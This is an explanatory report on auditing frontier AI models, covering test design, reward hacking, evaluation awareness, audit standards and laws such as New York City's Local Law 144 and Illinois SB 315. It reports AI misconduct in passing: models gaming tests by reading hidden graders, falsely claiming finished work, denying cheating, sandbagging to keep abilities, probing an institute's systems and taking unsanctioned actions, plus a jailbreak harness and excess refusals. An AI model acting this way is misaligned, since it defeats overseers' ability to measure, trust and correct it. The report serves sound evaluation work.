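Under OpenAI's guidance, the test setup depends on the claim the score is meant to support. A comparison needs the same conditions, or the same set of harnesses, for every model. A claim about a model's full ability needs the strongest setup a capable user would reasonably have. A test of safeguards should match the expected attacker's resources, because too small a budget can miss a serious attack and too large a budget can exaggerate how likely it is. When UK AISI's experts found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5, they used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to build a harness that carried the jailbreak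 from one turn to the next. Simpler prompting would have supported only a narrower claim about the safeguards.

An evaluator who tunes a harness on the same tasks she later uses to score the model will overestimate the model's abilities, so UK AISI uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

### Refusals, known answers and broken tasks

Switching off filters does not always stop a model from refusing test tasks. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with the biological filters disabled, but the model still refused so much of one multi-step test that SecureBio could draw only limited conclusions from it. OpenAI wants reports to state how many samples were affected by refusals.

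Contamination is mainly a risk with public tests, whose questions and answers may end up in a model's training data. A model that can browse the web may also find the answers during the test. Evaluators can write new tasks and keep them private, or check whether a model can recite details of a task before solving it. For one biology test, OpenAI asked scientists to write out laboratory procedures they had used. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several steps substantially. They then added mistakes for the model to find.

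A task can also be broken without anyone noticing. A capable model will fail if a file is missing or the answer key is wrong, and a weak model may pass if the answer is in a hidden folder. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a hacking task that the institute had accidentally made impossible. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's test systems, and it set off a security alert but did no damage.

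The institute found a similar pattern in the July 2026 incident in which models took unsanctioned actions against real people. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, UK AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. Difficulty doesn't fully explain the behavior, because in some runs the model broke rules even though it had the instructions to solve the task properly.

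### Reward hacking

In reward hacking, a model gets a high score in a way the evaluator did not intend, such as by reading the hidden tests used to grade its work. Reward hacking has had a large effect on METR's time horizons.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do most of its tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A few false successes on long tasks can therefore change the result substantially.

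METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by reward hacking. When METR excluded those successes, its estimate for the same model fell to about 6 hours.

None of METR's ways of handling cheating gave a reliable estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting cheating as failure can be too harsh, since a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the affected runs gave an estimate of 71 hours, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, and several of the long tasks that mattered most were left with no data. METR also notes that the wording of its prompts and instructions may affect how often models cheat.

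METR reported this behavior in June 2025, and UK AISI has since found that every model it checked for cheating attempted it at least some of the time. The institute used another language model to search the transcripts of its hacking tests for cheating, so its reported rates are minimums. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less.

Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor way to find out. When UK AISI asked models about their conduct, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. METR and UK AISI both rely partly on people reading transcripts, which takes time that evaluators may not have before a release.

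Cheating on a test matters beyond its effect on the score, because a model that cheats may also mislead its users. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a deliberately impossible programming task. In 29 percent of samples, the model falsely reported that it had finished, up from 7 percent for GPT-5.4.

### Models that notice the test

Most standard tests are easy for a model to recognize. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or a test. For each of six kinds of test, it labeled 98.9 to 100 percent of the records as tests, compared with only 5.4 percent of the real conversations. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Some of its apparent mistakes were conversations in which real users were trying out the model or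 asking for help with homework.

A model may recognize a test when asked without thinking about it unprompted, and neither proves that the model behaves differently as a result. GPT-5.5 got 99.6 percent right on Apollo's sandbagging test, even though Apollo had suggested that a high score might block its release. Apollo found signs that the model was aware of being tested in 52 percent of those samples but in none of the comparison runs, which didn't include the threat, so the threat itself probably revealed that it was a test.

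Apollo Research found in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing abilities. GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model that did not sandbag on any of Apollo's tasks of this kind. OpenAI may have trained the tendency out, or the model may have become better at recognising the test, and Apollo's results could not distinguish between these explanations. According to a forum post by Ivanov, Apollo gave evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6's alignment.

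Fewer signs that a model is aware of being tested do not prove that it is less aware. When these signs became less frequent in GPT-5.6 Sol, Apollo cautioned, in a statement quoted by the news site Forkast, that the model might be less aware of being tested or its awareness might be harder to see.

### Who the model thinks is asking

A model may also respond to the auditor's identity. Some products include information about the user in the model's input. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, includes the email address of a user who has logged in to an Anthropic account. In August 2026 the nonprofit laboratory Transluce published a study of what models do with such information.

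Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues drew up 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same affiliations, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. They gave Claude models each person's email address, name and occupation, then set the same tasks for each identity. The models had to predict their own behavior in a dilemma, estimate their chance of solving a hard problem, grade an answer, and respond to a borderline harmful request.

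The average differences were small. With well-known AI people, compared with ordinary users, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said and 1.5 points less confident of solving the problem. Its grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10. It refused the two groups' borderline requests about equally often. The shifts were similar but smaller for the invented AI employees.

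The effect was much larger for some individuals. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the confidence figure fell by 5 points, and the share of her borderline requests that Claude treated as suspicious fell by 7.3 points. For the linguist Emily Bender, suspicion rose by 14 points. A few large differences could arise by chance among 280 people, but Askell's drop in confidence was nearly eight standard deviations from the ordinary users' average. The researchers also compared her with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Confidence was lower for her on 22 of the models, and the difference was statistically significant on 16 of those.

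In the main experiment, a judge model found references to the user's identity in under 1 percent of trials, though it could read only summaries of the Claude models' reasoning. Some older models referred to the user much more often. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30 percent of its reasoning, compared with less than 3 percent for the latest Claude and GPT models.

A shift of one or two points would not change most audits' conclusions, and three of the four tasks measured a model's judgments rather than its actions. But the study shows that auditors can't assume a model responds to them as it does to other users. Repeating part of a test under an ordinary name would take little work and would help check for a difference.

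### Sampling real conversations

If models can recognize tests, auditors could look at what they do in ordinary use. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to observe models when the models don't suspect anyone is watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on its study, is not convinced by reviewing random conversations, replying that it "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen."

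Williams and colleagues tested a method that falls between the two positions. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last answer, and had a newer model write a replacement. Software then graded the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as lying about the use of tools, and searched for kinds nobody had listed. The study used about 1.3 million conversations. GPT-5.2 labeled the replayed conversations as tests 5.1 percent of the time, about as often as it did for real ones.

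The replays predicted real behavior fairly well. Where the rate of a misbehavior changed by at least half when a new model came out, the replays correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 comparisons, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. But for GPT-5.4 the replays did no better overall than assuming no change, and one forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

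That forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The behavior first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that replaying older conversations would have revealed it before release. This partly answers Steinhardt, since it shows that old conversations can reveal new faults in a new model. But it is only one case, and the fault was fairly common and already known to OpenAI when it ran the check.

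Steinhardt's objection holds for rare failures and for situations that have not happened yet. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and old conversations cannot show how people will use a tool that does not exist yet. Auditors would still need artificial tests for both.

Sampling also reduces users' privacy, because a person or a program has to process what they told a chatbot in private. OpenAI used only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models, removed identifying details automatically and published only totals. It also left out temporary chats and business accounts, among others. These exclusions make the sample less representative, and the people who opt out may well have the most sensitive questions.

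Outside auditors normally can't get such conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a substitute, WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. WildChat gave useful estimates for ordinary conversation, but for the six kinds of misbehavior most connected with tools and long tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. A company could instead run an auditor's checks on its private logs and return only totals, as Amsterdam did with its welfare records, but the auditor would have to trust the company to run them properly.

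### The same name, a different system

A valid score can go out of date when a developer changes a model but keeps its name. SecureBio tested two versions of GPT-5.5 before release, both slightly different from the released version, and planned to repeat its tests on the final version. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI warns that its scores for older models come from the latest versions of those models and may not match the scores it published at their launch.

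A model's behavior also changes while it is in service. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehavior often varied more while one model was in use than it changed when the next model replaced it. Changes to the system prompt and other adjustments may explain part of this variation, and an outsider would not necessarily know about them.

UK AISI suggested early on that evaluators retest a model after a significant update or when it gains a tool such as web search. Evaluation methods can change too, so a score also needs the date and version of the method. In March 2026, for example, METR corrected a calculation mistake that had affected its published time horizons.

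### What an audit report has to state

To interpret a score, a reader needs to know what claim it supports and what the auditor tested: the version and date, the settings, the tools and harness, and which safeguards were on. The report should give the budget and number of attempts, and say whether performance was still improving at the limit. It should also describe how the auditor checked for refusals, contamination, broken tasks, cheating, sandbagging and the model's awareness of being tested, and how any confirmed cases changed the score. OpenAI asks for nearly all of this in its guidance, with exceptions for security and confidentiality. Given the Transluce study, it would be sensible to add whose name and account the auditor used.

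UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5 on a cyber range shows how much these details matter. According to the system card, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens for each, on a range without the defensive tools a real company might have. Performance was still improving at the token limit. A headline saying that the model can break into a company's network by itself would leave out these conditions. UK AISI had two versions of the model, one with reduced refusals, and the card's account of the result doesn't specify which version completed the attack or in what harness, so a reader can't tell how close the successful system was to the one on sale.

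## Standards for doing, grading and reporting an audit

OpenAI's guidance on what an evaluator should report is one company's advice, which no auditor has to follow. A standard, an agreed document on how to do, judge or report an audit, would have more authority. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) found in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* that no standards existed to promote the quality or legitimacy of evaluations of general-purpose AI. Several relevant documents have appeared since, but Krywko reported in September 2026 that there was no standard for what a rigorous audit involves.

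Auditing needs four kinds of standard, and the documents published so far cover them unevenly.

| Kind of standard | What it settles | In an audit of a chatbot's election answers |
|---|---|---|
| Process | How the auditor works | How she picks the questions, and how many people mark each answer |
| Criteria | What she judges the system against | Which errors count, and how many are too many |
| Reporting | What she tells readers | The product, the date, the wording of each question and every mark |
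| Qualification | Who may do the work | What she must know about election law and statistics, and how she proves it |

Financial auditing has all four: auditing rules, accounting rules, a standard form of report and a licensed profession.

### How the auditor works

AEF-1, dated December 4, 2025, is the closest thing to a process standard for independent tests of the leading models. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation groups. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* lists speakers at the network's launch from Transluce, METR, RAND, SecureBio and AVERI, among others. AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions, which cover the terms on which evaluators work rather than the tests they run.

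SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, has published an account of how it meets the conditions. It asks for a version of the model close to the one the public will use and another without safeguards, and it must say in its public report if the access was insufficient. Its funding never depends on the results. It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and wording. The developer sees the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but cannot remove an unfavorable finding. If SecureBio withholds something, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

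The audit of HireVue's software would probably fail these conditions, because readers could not tell how much the company had shaped the audit's wording. But an evaluator could meet all of them and still run a poor test. She also can't force a developer to grant the access she requests, and can only report the refusal.

Governments have issued more detailed advice on the tests themselves. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is a guide for outside evaluators. The network's ten members include Britain, the United States, Singapore and the European Union. The guide covers tests graded by software, from defining what to measure to debugging the code. It recommends checking the software's grades against human judgments on a representative sample.

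The guide leaves out red teaming, tests of AI agents, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a particular way. It also leaves out the interpretation of results, the step that turns an evaluation into an audit. NIST's outline for a general standard on testing AI is similarly cautious. It proposes a framework for designing tests but avoids prescribing methods, because they are changing fast.

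An accounting firm hired to examine an AI company can already use ISAE 3000, a general assurance standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. Accountants use it for subjects other than past financial statements, such as a company's carbon emissions. It requires the practitioner to be independent, apply suitable criteria, gather enough evidence and put the conclusion in writing. The conclusion can give either reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner does enough work to state an opinion that the subject meets the criteria. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and reports only that they found nothing to suggest that it doesn't. ISAE 3000 has no rules on how to test a language model, so the firm would still need someone who knows how to do that.

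### What the auditor judges against

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 by two international standards bodies, is the best-known AI standard that companies can be certified against. It covers an organization's management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines it uses to run its AI work. The organization must assess risks and effects on people, assign responsibility, keep records, check its own performance and correct faults. It sets its own objectives and chooses controls to suit its risks.

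An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's system for managing AI, not the behavior of a particular model. Suppose a company promises to test its chatbot before every election, puts a manager in charge, logs the errors and reviews the log each month. An auditor could confirm all of this and properly certify the company even if the chatbot gave the wrong voter registration deadline in one answer out of five. The certificate would be good evidence that someone is likely to notice the errors, but no evidence of how common they are. To measure that, an auditor has to test a particular version of the chatbot.

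iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* outlines a European technical report that lists systems, data, design, claims, organizations and persons as different things an assessor may examine. The report also refers to different standards for the assessors: ISO/IEC 17021-1 for those who certify management systems, 17065 for those who certify products and 17025 for testing laboratories. An assessor who is competent at one of these jobs is not necessarily competent at another.

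Auditors have much less to certify a model's behavior against. One ISO/IEC specification covers the quality of AI systems, but according to the AI Standards Hub it gives no exact metrics or thresholds, because they vary with the system. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) offer a "maturity matrix" for grading how closely a system follows best practice. They tried their approach on a tool that tags business documents and another that allocates public housing resources, and found early signs that it could identify problems particular to each. Two trials are too few to support a general pass mark, but they suggest one method can suit quite different organizations.

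A certificate for behavior would also need a narrow scope. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that a finding should cover only the version, use, setting and users that the evaluator examined. Under that rule, a certificate for a chatbot that drafts emails would not cover the same model when an employer uses it to screen job applicants.

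### What the report discloses

STREAM is a checklist of what an AI developer's public report on a new model should disclose about its tests for chemical and biological risk. It has 28 items, but some are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. The items include the number of questions, how the answers were graded, which safeguards were on, how uncertain the score is and how human experts performed.

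Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which came out before STREAM. For most tests, two analysts marked the report separately, then all three analysts met to settle disagreements. The companies could object before publication.

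With partial credit, the o3 report met 11 of the 20 applicable items for one test but 8 of 22 for another. The best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. Of the 23 items, eight were fully met in at least one report, another eight were met only partly, and seven were not met in any. No report gave a sample question, gave full details of how the company had drawn out the model's best performance, or said what results would have proved its conclusion wrong.

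Some of the omissions affected what readers would conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent on a virology test, which suggested no progress. But OpenAI had used an easier format, in which the model picks a single correct answer. When SecureBio later required the models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model had beaten the experts on three of six tests and might have equaled them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

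A high STREAM score shows that a company described its test fully, which it can do even if the test is bad. STREAM also leaves out red teaming, and Reed and colleagues found that they could not apply the checklist without some subjective judgment. The three companies were among the most open at the time, so the comparison probably overstates how well the industry reports its tests.

Guidance for outside evaluators is less specific. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default and give enough detail for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and, where feasible, for other evaluators to repeat it. According to an AISI account, a discussion of evaluation practice left open how flexible a report template should be and which information evaluators should withhold.

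### Who may audit

ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. But Kalkar and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that neither the criteria nor the institutions exist to accredit or certify people who test models. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire "competent" auditors from 2028, so someone will have to define competence. In June, the European Union was still working out how independent and qualified outside evaluators should be, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to advise on the question.

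Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing from forensic science, where laboratories test their own staff's proficiency. An examiner could mix simulated cases into an evaluator's ordinary work without telling her which ones were tests. They also suggest approving organizations for particular kinds of work, so that a group qualified to assess AI tutors in classrooms would not automatically be approved to assess hacking tools. The mathematician Maurice Chiodo has a more demanding criterion. He told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. Few small evaluation groups could meet that criterion alone, though several might meet it together.

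An audit needs a sound method as well as qualified people. Kalkar and colleagues point out that applying a method correctly does not show that the method supports the evaluator's claim. Even a skilled tester using the single-answer virology format would have found no difference between o3 and o1.

### Four levels of assurance

A reader also needs to know how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers, AAL-1 to AAL-4. The level describes the auditor's confidence in a conclusion, favorable or not, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The cost estimates in the table come from Brundage and colleagues, who call them highly uncertain.

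| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | What she examines | What she can conclude | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Much of what the company states, including how it trained the model | One system, through an API, with filters on and off; some internal documents; key staff | She found no glaring problems in that system | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | That the company is not deliberately deceiving her | One or more systems with grey-box access; incident and decision records; staff in several departments; a sample of internal tests, which she repeats | Whether the company's practices match its policies, and whether it ran its tests as described | $1 million or more |
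| AAL-3, high | Far less, since she may examine any area of concern | All models with white-box access; major decisions as the company makes them; continuous monitoring over several years | How risky the company is as a whole, with subtle errors likely to come to light | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | That the chip supply chain and the cryptographic tools are sound | Hardware, tamper-evident logs and sites inspected without warning, by several independent teams | Whether the company keeps to its commitments even if it is trying to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

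These assurance levels differ from the access levels AL1 to AL3, which describe only what an evaluator receives. An assurance level also depends on what the evaluator does with that access and how much of the company the audit covers.

Coverage matters because an auditor can treat a part as if it were the whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. If a company protected its public API well but left the computers that store its models exposed, an auditor who tested only the API would badly underestimate the risk of theft. At AAL-1, an auditor spends a few weeks, or at most a few months, on a single system and relies heavily on what the company tells her, so she can rule out only some of these errors.

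Brundage and colleagues placed the best audits they knew of in January 2026, such as METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report, at AAL-1. They acknowledge that some other fields would not count such work as an audit. They expected AAL-2 to become possible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting secrets and standardizing methods. Apollo Research's four months inside OpenAI would be long enough for AAL-2, but that level also requires broad access to records and staff, and Apollo is working under rules that limit the scope of its access.

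The two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, need technology that is not ready. To rule out a hidden model, an auditor would have to account for how the company used its computing power and obtain cryptographic evidence of what it trained. AAL-4 adds checks on the chips themselves and logging software that has been mathematically proved correct. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible for now, and suggest early and late 2027 as possible dates if serious investment begins soon. Those dates look optimistic, because even Google DeepMind's small double-blind test in August 2026 required the evaluator to trust some code it could not inspect.

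The levels suit commissioned audits of whole companies. An uninvited test of a chatbot's election answers would not fit any of them, even if its conclusion were sound.

### Can there be an audit without an agreed standard?

A skeptic could argue that, until there is an agreed standard, all of this work is tests and opinions rather than auditing. An auditor judges evidence against a criterion. If every auditor picks her own, two of them can examine the same system and reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake. Readers then learn as much about the auditor's preferences as about the system.

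An audit needs a criterion, but it doesn't have to come from a standards body. Metaxa's group judged chatbots against state abortion law, and Lighthouse Reports judged Rotterdam's model against a promise Accenture had made. ISAE 3000 lets a practitioner use criteria developed for a single engagement, as long as they are suitable and the report's readers can see them. If the criteria are a company's own claims, the company can make them easy to meet. For example, an auditor may confirm that a developer ran 40 safety tests, as it claimed, without learning whether 40 were enough.

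Evaluators can reach opposite verdicts, as they did in the COMPAS dispute, but there the published counts let readers see why. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency that backed the researchers' copyright exemption, also relies on disclosure in *Independent Evaluations* (2024). It accepts that independent evaluations presented as audits need criteria for both the audit and the auditor. Where no consensus standard exists, it says the auditor may weigh several factors instead, and it considers it critical that she disclose her scope and method.

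Auditors would need a lot of judgment to apply NTIA's own list of factors, which covers whether the system suits its purpose, whether the risks are low enough, whether the data are of adequate quality, and whether the company monitors the system and deals with new risks. Careful auditors could easily disagree about what counts as "enough" or "adequate". One organization that commented to NTIA wanted audits to stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions, because courts might hold auditors liable for false assurance. Auditors can answer such questions more consistently, but audits built on them tend to focus on facts that are easy to check. For example, confirming that a company has a plan for serious incidents is much easier than confirming that the plan would work.

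Disclosure helps less when the evidence is secret. Outsiders can't repeat METR's review of Anthropic's unredacted report, so they have to rely on METR's judgment. Agreed rules on how to conduct an audit and who is qualified to do it would help most in cases like this.

Auditors can assess a system without an agreed standard, but their verdict can't serve as a certificate. A certificate is useful because people who have never studied the method know what the holder had to achieve. UK AISI has similarly described the science as too new for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe, though it still values them as a check on companies' claims.

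### Too early or too late

Kalkar and colleagues worry that a lucrative market could reduce evaluation to streamlined checklists with little scientific rigor. The virology test shows how an early standard could encourage this. If a rule written in early 2025 had required the single-answer format, every developer could have complied, and the reports would still not have shown o3's improvement. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly warns that evaluators who automate their grading may become biased toward measuring whatever software can score.

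Waiting also has drawbacks. All three reports that Reed and colleagues examined used some version of the virology test, but none gave both the margin of error and the human experts' scores. Google DeepMind left out the scores, and OpenAI and Anthropic left out the margin of error. Auditors who set their own standards can also set them low, and a company that chooses its auditor has a reason to look for one who will.

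Some standards are riskier to set early than others. Reporting rules should stay useful for longer, because readers will want to know the model's version and the number of attempts whatever the test is. A required test or pass mark can become obsolete when the next model comes out. It makes sense to agree on reporting and working conditions now, and to add tests and thresholds as evidence for them accumulates.

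Kalkar and colleagues propose, roughly, that new obligations take effect as methods mature and that evaluators disclose when no reliable method exists for a question. "Insufficient evidence" would be a valid finding, so a company could not pass by withholding information. The plan's weakness is that developers could keep arguing that a method was not ready. Brundage and colleagues would have a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" set the standards, subject to government approval. Companies under audit would then at least not be the ones deciding whether a method is ready.

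## Laws and agreements that require audits

Some governments have required audits without waiting for agreed methods. New York City's Local Law 144, a hiring law that took effect in July 2023, was the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial software. Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest AI developers from 2028, and six companies have promised the White House to hire auditors by the end of 2026. Of the three, only the New York City law has been in effect long enough to have a track record.

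### The impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers who use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. The employer must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor must report how candidates of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two fare.

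The main result is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group chosen most often:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. Dividing each rate by the higher one gives impact ratios of 1 for men and 0.8 for women. For a tool that scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median in place of the selection rate.

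American employers often compare these ratios with 0.8. Under a federal rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination that deserves investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can comply by publishing it, though other discrimination laws still apply.

The employer also largely decides whether the law applies. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit.

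### Looking for the audits

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes how 155 Cornell University students looked for the audits as job seekers might. In October and November 2023, they searched for material from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers. In all, they obtained audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, only 14 had posted an audit.

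An employer with no posted audit may still be complying with the law. It may not use such a tool, or it may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may also be hiding a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers who comply but not the ones who don't. Of the 26 employers who replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

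The results that employers published looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a financial reason not to post low ratios. The researchers calculated that the law's penalties come to at most $547,500 a year, while a low ratio could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. They could not prove that employers were withholding bad results, but they knew of one employer that had taken down an audit with low ratios.

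Gerchick and colleagues later spent hundreds of hours assembling a larger collection of 44 reports, published by early November 2024 and containing 116 audits of particular tools and jobs. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier count of nine in 386, because an audit contains many ratios and was included in the 53 percent if even one was low.

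In 83 percent of the audits, the data behind the ratios lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the tool in the example had also assessed 20 people of unknown sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 / 120, or 33 percent, and their impact ratio would be 0.67. If the tool advanced all 20 women, the rate would be 60 / 120 and the ratio would be 1. The published ratio of 0.8 could therefore be much too high or much too low.

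Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many people had missing data, and found that 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, which they accept is unlikely. When they assumed that the people with missing data were spread across groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the share fell to 28 percent.

The law permits audits to use "test data" when there are too few records of real applicants, and 16 percent of the reports did so. In at least one case, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores, so the result seems to have had little to do with the tool. An employer may also rely on data pooled from several employers, even if the pool includes few or none of its own applicants.

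In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city agency that enforces the law, covering July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the agency had checked the audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, though these are not confirmed violations. The agency had also not followed its own written procedure or consulted the city's technology office.

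The agency also depended on complaints from the public, most of which may never have reached it. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75 percent were misrouted. The agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations and says it will interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

### State laws on the largest developers

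Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires the largest AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year. Illinois was the third state to regulate the safety of these developers, after California and New York, and its audit requirement goes further than those states' laws (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill was much less contentious than most technology laws, passing the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

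The audit requirement applies to "large frontier developers", which are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes as a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident could involve a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without supervision or escaping its developer's control. The law does not cover harms such as a chatbot giving voters the wrong registration deadline.

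The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The Act requires each developer to publish and follow a safety framework, in which it sets its own risk thresholds. The developer therefore sets part of the standard it is audited against. If it set lax thresholds and kept to them, an auditor might have little to report.

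Auditors can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company can require them to read the materials on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. These rules suit the review of documents and decisions. It is less clear whether auditors could also insist on testing the model, or a version of it without safeguards.

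Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The law firm Latham & Watkins writes that the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive a redacted copy, but Cooley (2026), another law firm, mentions no redactions in the version for officials. Officials who see only the redacted text cannot judge whether the company was right to remove the rest.

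According to Cooley, auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have general standards they could apply, but there is no agreed way to audit a frontier developer. Capitol News Illinois reports that lawmakers moved the starting date from 2027 to 2028. They also clarified the auditors' qualifications and the content of the audit in response to concerns from Anthropic and the state's emergency management agency, among others.

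New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 use the same size thresholds but don't require an audit. Developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they use outside assessors, but they decide how much those assessors do. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, or within 24 hours in either state if there is imminent danger. The published frameworks still give auditors specific promises to check.

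### Europe's code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Signatories that develop the most advanced models commit to having outside evaluators test those models for systemic risks. An Illinois auditor instead checks whether a company complies with a statute.

The Code does not define "appropriate" access. In June 2026, after companies had already made the commitment, the EU was still working out who would qualify as an evaluator.

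| Rule | Who must be audited | Against what | Access | Who reads the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | The Act and the company's own framework | Materials reasonably necessary, under the company's security rules | State officials; the public, in summary and with redactions |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Nobody | No audit criterion | None guaranteed | The public reads the frameworks; the state gets incident reports |
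| California SB 53, since 2026 | Nobody | No audit criterion | None guaranteed | The public reads the frameworks; the state gets incident reports |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories' most advanced models | Systemic risks | "Appropriate", usually for at least 20 business days | The European Commission's AI Office |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | The companies' own controls | Not defined | A committee of each company's board |

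### The White House accord

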